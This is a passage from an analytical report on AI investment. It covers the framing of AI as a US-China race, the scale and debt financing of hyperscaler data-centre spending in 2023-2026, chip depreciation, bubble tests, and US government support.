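Newer funds may make such cases more common and harder to identify. Caixin's *China's Big Fund III Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024) points to tension between investors who want returns and chipmakers that struggle to make a profit. The government has since called for "patient capital", meaning money from investors who will wait longer. Li's *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the insurer China Life planned to supply almost all of a new 5 billion yuan chip fund. An investor who has agreed to ignore early losses will take longer to recognise a company that will never succeed.

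### Debt, ownership and slow losses

The two cases differ in much more than their attitude to foreign rivals.

| | American telecoms | Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Private lenders and shareholders | State funds, local governments and state-owned banks |
| Main pressure to stop | Debt payments and falling share prices | Decisions by officials |
| Early evidence of trouble | Published traffic estimates, 1998 | Missed target, 2020 |
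| General cutback | 2001 | None by late 2026 |

Security framing could explain China's longer delay, but so could state ownership or the lack of debt. The American export controls complicate the comparison further, because they strengthened the case for spending after China had missed its target. The telecoms boom continued despite evidence of overinvestment and ended in a severe crash without an arms race, but it does not show whether an arms race would have made the crash worse.

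China's spending has not led to a comparable crash, but critics can argue that public money only slows the correction. Suppose a factory has already lost 10 billion yuan and will lose another 2 billion each year it stays open. A private lender would close it at once and report a loss of 10 billion. A city that kept it open for five years would lose 20 billion, twice as much, but there would be no visible crash because the loss would be spread over its budgets at 4 billion a year.

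Defenders of public funding can reply that a sudden crash also creates losses. Noam describes how falling share prices reduce how much companies can borrow, which spreads trouble to sound businesses. American Internet traffic grew by about 85 per cent in 2002, yet carriers were cutting investment sharply and engineers with similar skills were all looking for work at once. If closing the factory suddenly caused 12 billion yuan of such damage, the total loss would be 22 billion, slightly more than the loss from keeping it open for five years.

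That reply is a good reason to spread the cost of a failure, but a weaker reason to keep the factory open, because the city could close it immediately and use the 2 billion yuan saved each year to pay suppliers and help workers find other jobs.

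## How AI came to be described as a race with China, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, three years after setting up the first Big Fund for chips, China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies and officials soon began to describe AI as a race between the two countries, and by July 2025 the White House had put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI policy. People who use the phrase disagree about what winning would achieve, and China's government probably does not have the same goal.

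### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

Journalist Yi-Ling Liu's Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, is where she traces the framing to the Chinese plan. Soon after the plan appeared, the defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank paid for an article in The Atlantic that presented AI as a contest at least as important as the space race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that such rhetoric could make conflict more likely and lead developers to neglect safety, but they accepted that it reflected real changes, including China's ambitions.

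In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was one of the people behind the export controls of October 2022.

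After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people in Washington began to see the race as one to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some officials believed AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply.

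In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that this view was gaining influence but had not yet significantly changed military or industrial policy. Most American politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China, which did not require building any particular kind of AI first.

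The Trump administration kept the language of a race but changed its meaning. Its July 2025 action plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and proposes lighter regulation, faster approval of data centres and more government purchases. But White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined winning as having the world run on American technology.

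The two meanings lead to opposite policies on chips. Biden's officials tried to win by keeping advanced chips out of China, whereas Sacks argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China would have less reason to develop its own. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes national security experts' anger when the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling some chips to China.

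Companies and officials were describing AI as a race with China several years before the AI build-out began in 2023, so this framing could have contributed to the build-out from the start. The timing does not show that it did, because ChatGPT's success gave investors a commercial reason to spend.

### What the promoters asked for

Liu's article draws on a study she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. In its examples, people use the same argument to support very different requests.

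| Who | Argument about China | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars from the government |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Restrictions would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
| Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces | America had to lead in military AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
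| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Safety rules would let China take the lead | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |
| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI had to prevail over Chinese authoritarian AI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
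| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |

Some of the requests succeeded. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. These are large sums for the two companies, but Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so military orders were not the main source of money for the AI boom.

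Many of the other requests were for fewer rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the idea behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that developing AI faster does more for national security than reducing its risks through oversight. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Supporters said America would lose the race without it.

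Lighter regulation can increase investment without any public spending. A company that gets permission for a data centre sooner, or does not have to pay for the text it uses to train a model, can expect a better return.

### Sincere belief and commercial interest

DARPA's director later admitted to exaggerating the threat from Japan, but no one in Liu's account has admitted to doing so about China. The closest evidence is a New Yorker report that Liu cites, in which a US official concluded that Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project "was just being used as a sales pitch". This is the official's opinion of Altman's motives, and Altman may have believed the claim.

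People can also profit from something they believe. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that mainly buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies. He gains if others accept his argument, but someone who sincerely believed it would probably make the same investments. Similarly, Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Each company's view of how America should win matches its interests, but this does not show that either is insincere.

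Critics of the framing have funding and authorship ties of their own. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported two research organisations that she says helped to shape Biden's policy towards China. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 warning and the study behind Liu's article, and also wrote the essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. These works therefore do not independently confirm one another.

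In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the essay's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating on purpose.

The difference matters most when new evidence appears. A sincere believer who learns that China is not doing what they assumed may stop asking for more money, but someone who uses the argument for commercial advantage has a reason to keep repeating it.

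### The case that the rivalry is real

China's government treats AI as a strategic technology. In 2025 President Xi Jinping called for mobilising national resources to speed up the use of AI throughout the economy. According to Lawfare, once the leadership identifies a technology as strategic, it pushes local governments, banks and companies to support that technology. China's chip programme developed in much the same way.

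AI also has military uses already. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) cites autonomous drones and software that helps select targets. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is a powerful tool for breaking through cyber defences. Some analysts fear that more advanced systems could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would weaken a country's ability to deter a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this.

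Katzke and Futerman argue that to provide a decisive military advantage, the new AI would have to improve military power so quickly that rivals could neither catch up nor intervene, and would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Better drones or hacking would fall far short of this. A smaller advantage would still be worth paying for, but it could not justify spending as if national survival depended on it.

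The strongest evidence that the rivalry is real is how quickly Chinese models improved. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) says that China's best models were far behind in mid-2023, but that leading Chinese companies were soon producing competitive ones. Abiri cites a measure by which the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. In the missile gap and the fifth-generation scare, by contrast, the rival was much further behind than many Americans believed.

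In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict competitors from using their models this way.

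In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) quotes an American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one reason among several.

There is also some evidence of covert interference. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, writes that OpenAI reported finding China-linked accounts using its models to influence American arguments about AI policy. OpenAI has an interest in discrediting opposition to data centres, but the operation could still be real.

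Aschenbrenner also argues for staying ahead because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before America could use such a lead, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using one for safety.

A narrow lead is also less valuable. Abiri argues that it is unwise to give up safety rules for an advantage that lasts only months. The same reasoning applies to spending. If Chinese companies can copy much of what a new American model does, each extra billion dollars extends the lead by less, and some of the benefit goes to those companies.

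### Different aims and no finish line

Critics of the race framing mainly argue that China is not trying to reach AGI first, even if it wants to lead in AI. China's most detailed national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on using AI in existing industries, partly to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.

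The government's actions are consistent with these documents. It has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, which a large state AGI project would probably need. Private investment is also much smaller than in America. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, has raised about $2 billion in total, less than a sixth of what Microsoft has put into OpenAI.

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* disputes the idea of a national race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes another argument against it, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. If that is right, a change in Chinese policy would do little to slow American spending.

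However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's emphasis on practical uses may also reflect a shortage of advanced chips and money. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that putting everything into computing power would not make sense for Chinese laboratories with such limited resources. Their aims could change if they could get more chips. A secret project could also exist without appearing in public documents.

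American policy does not always look like a race to AGI either. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has repeatedly relaxed its controls on chips, even allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would have a strong reason not to relax these controls.

Another objection is that nobody has agreed on a finish line. In the Moon race, both sides could see who had landed, but AI has no comparable event. Some researchers say AGI already exists, while others think it is decades away. "Global dominance" is even harder to test, because an American lead this year might disappear next year. Without a finish line, officials and companies have no obvious time to cut spending, whatever their motives.

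Both countries may also become more competitive because each believes the other is racing. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and Chinese retaliation as a snowball effect. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American action plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

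This evidence suggests that the United States and China are rivals in military AI, cyber operations and the market for models. It gives much less support to the claim that China's government is racing to AGI, which is the argument most often used to justify almost unlimited spending.

### Talks on guardrails in 2026

The United States and China have started to cooperate on some of AI's risks. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that, after a summit in September, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump also declared that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

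Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America (2026).

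These promises concern safety and human control, so both countries could keep them without spending less. The talks do show that governments can cooperate while describing each other as competitors. The talks might eventually reduce spending if each side became less afraid of what the other would do with a lead, but it is too early to see this effect.

### Does race framing change support for spending?

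Many Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 people rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent called US leadership extremely or very important, a stricter threshold than a rating of 6.

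However, Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled preferred stricter regulation even if it meant giving up the lead to China.

Polls cannot show whether race framing caused these opinions. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tested the effect of different messages in an experiment for the Center for the Governance of AI. They randomly divided 2,000 Americans into four groups and told all of them that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning.

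One of the four groups read nothing more. The second read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The other two read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk for one group and from Stephen Hawking for the other. All participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

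The message about staying ahead of China made little difference. The warning with Musk's quotation reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent, but the warning with Hawking's had little effect. Both warnings described the same danger, so the result may have depended on the speaker or the wording. On average, people weakly supported both military investment and cooperation, and many saw no conflict between the two.

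The experiment could not compare race framing with no race framing, because even the first group had read about an arms race. The message about staying ahead may have had so little effect because it added little to what people had just been told. Zhang and Dafoe published their results almost four years before ChatGPT came out, and people may respond differently now.

Other experiments have found that rivalry can change people's attitudes. In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, messages about a threat from China shifted the foreign-policy views of Democrats and Republicans in the same direction, whoever delivered them. In *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, reminders of competition with America over AI, or of American sanctions, made Chinese internet users more willing to share personal data with private companies.

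None of these experiments measures investment. Participants gave opinions about policy or personal data, and did not decide how much a government or company should spend. The contest experiments by Linster and colleagues did involve real spending, but the players had no foreign rival. Researchers could combine the two methods by repeating those contests and telling only some players that their opponents represent a rival country.

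## The AI build-out of 2023 to 2026: its size, its funding and whether it is too large

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power supply. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the largest hyperscalers, the few companies that run the biggest cloud data centres and rent out their computing power. Meta builds on a similar scale, but mostly for its own products.

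All four raised their forecasts for 2026 during the year, according to figures collected by Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Company | Forecast in January ($ billion) | Forecast in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | at least 640 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than its July one, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

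Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. The research firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, expects all nine to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Part of that increase will go to higher equipment prices, as EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) points out, so computing capacity will grow more slowly than the budgets.

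### Size relative to the economy

The four companies' spending of $730 billion is about 2.3 per cent of American GDP, which is about $32 trillion in 2026. Business investment is usually 13 or 14 per cent of GDP, so their spending equals about a sixth of the usual business total.

| Spending | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railway construction | 1870s and 1880s, average | about 2.5% |
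| NASA, including Apollo | 1966, the peak | about 0.75% |
| Telecoms companies' investment | 2000, the peak | a little over 1% |
| Four AI companies | 2026 | about 2.3% |
| Four AI companies, if they spend $1 trillion | 2027 | about 3% |

The build-out is therefore about three times as large as the space programme at its peak and about twice as large as the telecoms boom. The table uses Kantor and Whalley's figure for NASA's 1966 budget, $5.9 billion, which is higher than Gisler and Sornette's. The AI figures are rough because they include data centres in other countries and Amazon's warehouses, but leave out Oracle and many smaller builders.

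Much of the money also leaves the United States. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, traced the spending through the national accounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They covered the first three quarters of 2025, when purchases of computers were growing at annual rates of between 46 and 104 per cent. If a company pays $100 for a server and $70 of that goes to factories in Asia, investment rises by $100 but GDP rises by only $30, because statisticians subtract imports. They conclude that the boom contributed less to American growth than the headline figures suggest. By the same reasoning, a sudden halt would directly reduce American GDP by less than 2.3 per cent, and Taiwan and South Korea would bear part of the loss.

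### From profits to borrowing

At first the four companies could pay for the build-out from their profits, but they are now close to the limit of what those profits can cover. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

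Companies can cover the gap by selling bonds. Meta took on $25 billion of new debt in the second quarter of 2026. Companies can also rent buildings that someone else has paid for. Meta is supplying only 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease them when they open in 2028 and 2029. Most of the remaining money for the Louisiana site came through Blue Owl, a private credit firm, which lends investors' money outside the banks and public bond markets. Arrangements like these keep Meta's reported spending and debt down for now, although it still has to pay rent.

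*美股财报季后的思考* (2026), an article on the American results season by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft took on almost $900 billion of new AI commitments in three months. By the end of September, Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Some of these commitments will become capital expenditure, while others are for rent and electricity. They could delay a cutback for purely commercial reasons, because a company that loses faith in AI next year will still have to honour its contracts.

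The companies that develop the models depend more on outside investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest public offering on record, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's operating losses since its founding at less than $13.5 billion. Most of the net loss must therefore have come from outside its ordinary business, probably from accounting charges linked to its rising valuation.

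Suppliers and customers also invest in each other. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which rented computers from Microsoft. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which runs largely on Amazon's cloud. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all renting the cloud company's computers, it reports $10 billion of revenue although no outside customer has paid anything. The investment may still be sound if the developer later finds enough customers. Until then, the revenue is weak evidence of demand, and it could disappear at the same time as the investment loses its value.

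### How long a chip lasts

A company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, give a simple condition for breaking even. Annual revenue must be at least

*C*/*L* + *O* + *rK*,

where *C* is the purchase cost, *L* is the useful life in years, *O* is the annual running cost, *K* is the capital tied up and *r* is the return that investors require.

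Suppose a company buys $100 billion of servers, pays $10 billion a year to run them and must earn 10 per cent on its money. The table shows the revenue it needs in the first year.

| Useful life | Cost of wear ($ billion) | Running cost ($ billion) | Return to investors ($ billion) | Revenue needed ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 16.7 | 10 | 10 | 36.7 |
| 5 years | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
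| 4 years | 25 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 3 years | 33.3 | 10 | 10 | 53.3 |
| 2 years | 50 | 10 | 10 | 70 |

Cutting the life from six years to three raises the revenue needed by 45 per cent.

Google spreads the cost of most of its servers and networking equipment over six years. If the equipment became worthless after three, Google would have to report the remaining half of the cost as a loss all at once. About 65 per cent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes on such equipment. If the same were true of all four companies, halving the life of the equipment they buy in 2026 would add about $79 billion to their annual costs, more than OpenAI's annual revenue.

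Nobody yet knows which estimate of the chips' useful life is right. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, which gives owners a reason to scrap old ones. But while computing power is scarce, customers will rent old chips for easier work. The chips' useful life also affects how much would still be useful after a crash. The spare fibre from the telecoms boom stayed useful. Google expects its data centres to last between seven and 40 years, but they account for only about 35 per cent of its infrastructure spending, so less of the AI build-out would keep its value.

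### Signs of overinvestment

OpenAI's finances are the clearest recent warning. At the end of November 2026 its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The company expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its asking valuation.

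On the day the news came out, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, fell 12 per cent. Nvidia's fell 8 per cent, though its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee the previous day had also worried investors.

Two months of flat revenue are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, and OpenAI's revenue had grown by 50 per cent between the second and third quarters. Some customers disliked its newest model and had good alternatives from Anthropic and Google, so demand may have moved to competitors. OpenAI also has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover almost three years of losses at the current rate. But Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter too, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. One disappointing OpenAI model would not explain a slowdown at both companies as easily.

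Each of these companies matters more because the market is concentrated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers' models account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. The cloud companies depend on the same few developers for part of their growth. OpenAI's yearly cash loss is almost as large as its annualised revenue, so investors fund a large part of its spending on computing.

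Official warnings began before much of the recent borrowing. In October 2025 the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said the AI boom might end like the dot-com boom but was less likely to cause a financial crisis, because companies were not paying for it with debt. That December the Bank of England warned that AI companies' growing use of credit could turn a fall in share prices into losses for lenders. The cash flows and lease commitments of 2026 support the Bank's concern and weaken Gourinchas's reassurance.

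Carpinelli and colleagues also see a risk over the next few years, because owners must replace equipment often and cannot be sure of future demand. They did not think either problem was holding back the economy in early 2026.

### Signs that demand is real

The AI companies have more customers than they can serve, unlike the telecoms companies, which built for traffic that did not exist. In July 2026 Google's finance chief said that computing power had been in short supply for several quarters. Google's cloud business had $514 billion of unfilled orders, and the company was renting chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026), a Chinese report on the results of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

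OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, though many pay nothing. Business customers matter more for revenue, and Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025.

AI has improved quickly enough to give customers new reasons to buy. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By December the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

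By a rough calculation, $100 billion of investment needs about $33 billion of revenue a year. This assumes that 65 per cent goes on servers that last six years and 35 per cent on buildings that last 20, with the same running costs and required return as before. The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so that year's investment needs about $82 billion a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that a data centre usually takes about two years to start earning, so the revenue should have been arriving in 2026.

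In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 37 per cent to $42.2 billion, and Google's by 64 per cent to $22.4 billion. At an annual rate, the two increases total about $80 billion, not counting Microsoft's cloud or any extra advertising revenue that AI brought to Meta. Some of this growth came from equipment bought in 2025, and some of the customers were AI developers spending investors' money. Even so, the spending of 2024 does not look like obvious overinvestment.

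The spending of 2026 will be much harder to justify, because by the same calculation it requires about $240 billion of additional annual revenue by 2028, or about $320 billion if servers last only three years. Jassy expects Amazon's cloud to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. If he is right, and Google and Microsoft do about as well, the companies could earn that much. If growth slows to 20 per cent, they probably could not, and they would also have to pay for their 2027 investment.

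Those sums count only what the companies earn, and leave out any spillovers.

### Tests for a bubble

Wang and Chen propose a more systematic way to judge whether AI is a bubble. They first measure how much each company depends on AI, then estimate what its future profits are worth today. If the market price is 50 per cent above that value, the excess might be a bubble, or the estimate might have left out products the company has yet to develop.

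The next step is to look at how prices move. One statistical test checks whether each price increase leads to a larger one. Another checks for the accelerating swings that Sornette and other physicists associate with an approaching crash. Wang and Chen would combine the results with measures of publicity and share sales, and with the break-even condition for data centres. They would then place each part of the industry in one of four groups, from a sound "buildout" to a "fragile bubble".

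Each test has weaknesses. Prices can accelerate because profits are accelerating, and small changes in the assumed profit margin or chip lifespan can make the same company look cheap or expensive. Wang and Chen cite earlier research which found that industries whose shares have risen sharply are more likely to crash, but do not give investors lower returns on average.

They conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They think prices are best supported among suppliers of chips and cloud computing, which already have large revenues. Nvidia's quarterly sales, for example, had reached $81.6 billion. They are more worried about the private valuations of model developers, software companies with thin profits, and speculative data centres.

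Wang and Chen did not run their own tests, so their verdict is a judgement based on other people's evidence. It is also easy to defend, because almost any large boom contains some overpriced companies. The healthy parts of the industry are less separate from the rest than the verdict implies. Nvidia's sales are real, but they depend on spending by cloud companies and developers whose returns are uncertain. Wang and Chen do list this dependence as a hypothesis for later research.

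### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Strong Chinese models have twice made investors doubt whether American companies needed to spend so much. The first, released by DeepSeek in January 2025, performed about as well as leading American models, and DeepSeek reported a much lower training cost. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion.

Within two weeks, Alphabet still forecast $75 billion of capital expenditure for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending. Technology shares recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced large investments, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article.

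The second shock came on 17 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot presented Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Share indexes in South Korea and Taiwan fell more than 6 per cent (ChinaTechNews, *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances*, 2026). In the United States, the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent, Nvidia shares fell 2.2 per cent, and an index of chip companies closed 20 per cent below its recent peak (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market*, 2026).

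Kimi K3 was only partly responsible. Chip shares had already been falling, and Alphabet's shares had dropped almost 4.5 per cent the day before, after reports that it had delayed one of its own models.

Five days after Kimi K3 appeared, Alphabet raised its spending forecast for 2026 by $15 billion. Amazon and Meta raised theirs before the end of the month. Kimi K3 probably did not cause Alphabet's increase, since a company can hardly redesign a plan of that size in five days, but it did not prevent the increase either.

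Investors feared that cheaper models would reduce the demand for chips. Whether they do depends on how much more people use AI when the price falls. If a new model needs half as much computing power per question and people ask three times as many questions, the total computing power needed rises by 50 per cent. If they ask only 50 per cent more questions, it falls by 25 per cent. Lango (2026), who writes for investors, reports in *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3* that Moonshot soon ran short of chips to serve its customers, and takes the shortage as a sign that cheap models increase demand.

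Cloud revenue grew faster after DeepSeek than before it, so the companies that kept building in 2025 were probably right on commercial grounds. This makes the episode weaker evidence than it first appears that rivalry with China keeps spending going after bad news. The Kimi K3 episode also seems to fit that claim, but it is too early to say whether continuing to build after it was commercially right.

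### Commercial rivalry and rivalry with China

The companies' budgets seem to follow customers' orders more closely than Chinese progress, which suggests that they are not spending mainly to stay ahead of China. When Alphabet raised its forecast in July, its executives talked about cloud customers they could not yet serve. Jassy described Amazon's spending as a once-in-a-lifetime business opportunity. Fitzgerald, who counts executives' mentions of superintelligence in results presentations, found none at Amazon or Google in the latest quarter.

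The same industry talks about China when it wants something from the government. Executives may believe both arguments, but shareholders, who provide most of the money, hear the commercial one.

The American companies also spend far more than they would need to match their Chinese competitors. Subtracting the four American companies' $730 billion from TrendForce's total for nine companies leaves about $230 billion for Oracle and the four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) combined. The four American companies therefore outspend the Chinese ones by more than three to one. Someone who believed that a long lead over China was essential might still want such a gap, but competition among the American companies is a simpler explanation.

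That competition could by itself cause too much investment. In the standard contest model, four equal rivals together spend 75 per cent of the prize's value, and they spend more than it is worth if they overestimate that value by more than a third. Wang and Chen describe some cloud investment as defensive, because a company that does not build may lose its business customers to one that does. Each company can have a good reason to build even if together they build too much.

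Direct military demand is tiny. The Pentagon's AI request for 2024 was less than 1 per cent of what the four companies spent that year. Security arguments may have more influence through faster permits, lighter regulation and investors' hopes of government support. No one has measured how much investment these add, but even a 10 per cent increase in the four companies' spending would be about $70 billion a year. As a share of GDP, that would be more than a quarter of what NASA received at its peak.

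## Government support for AI and the prospect of a rescue, 2025 to 2026

The United States government encourages the AI build-out but pays for very little of it. Its best-known investment, a stake in the chipmaker Intel, cost $8.9 billion, about 1 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026. Some investors expect far more help if the boom fails. President Trump encouraged them somewhat in November 2026 by persuading Nvidia's board to take back its chief executive.

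### What the government has supplied

Four of the larger direct commitments date from the second half of 2025.

| Support | Amount | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | up to $800 million | A limit of $200 million each, not a payment |
| Shares in Intel | $8.9 billion | The government had already awarded Intel this money as grants |
| Loan guarantee for American Electric Power's transmission lines | $1.6 billion | The lines serve other customers as well as data centres |
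| Loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island | $1 billion | Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity |

Together they total $12.3 billion, or 1.7 per cent of the $730 billion that the four technology companies expect to spend in 2026. The true subsidy is smaller, because the borrowers must repay their loans and the government can sell its Intel shares. Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing for AI. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year's use of their models for a dollar.

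Tax relief is probably worth more. A law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits at once. At a 21 per cent tax rate, a company that buys $100 of servers saves $21 immediately instead of $4.20 a year for five years. The total is the same, but having the money sooner is worth about $3.50 to a company that needs a 10 per cent return. If equipment makes up 65 per cent of the four companies' spending, as it does at Google, the gain is about $16 billion a year. The previous law already allowed part of this deduction, so the 2025 change added perhaps $13 billion of that. The relief is not specific to AI, since any business that buys equipment gets it.

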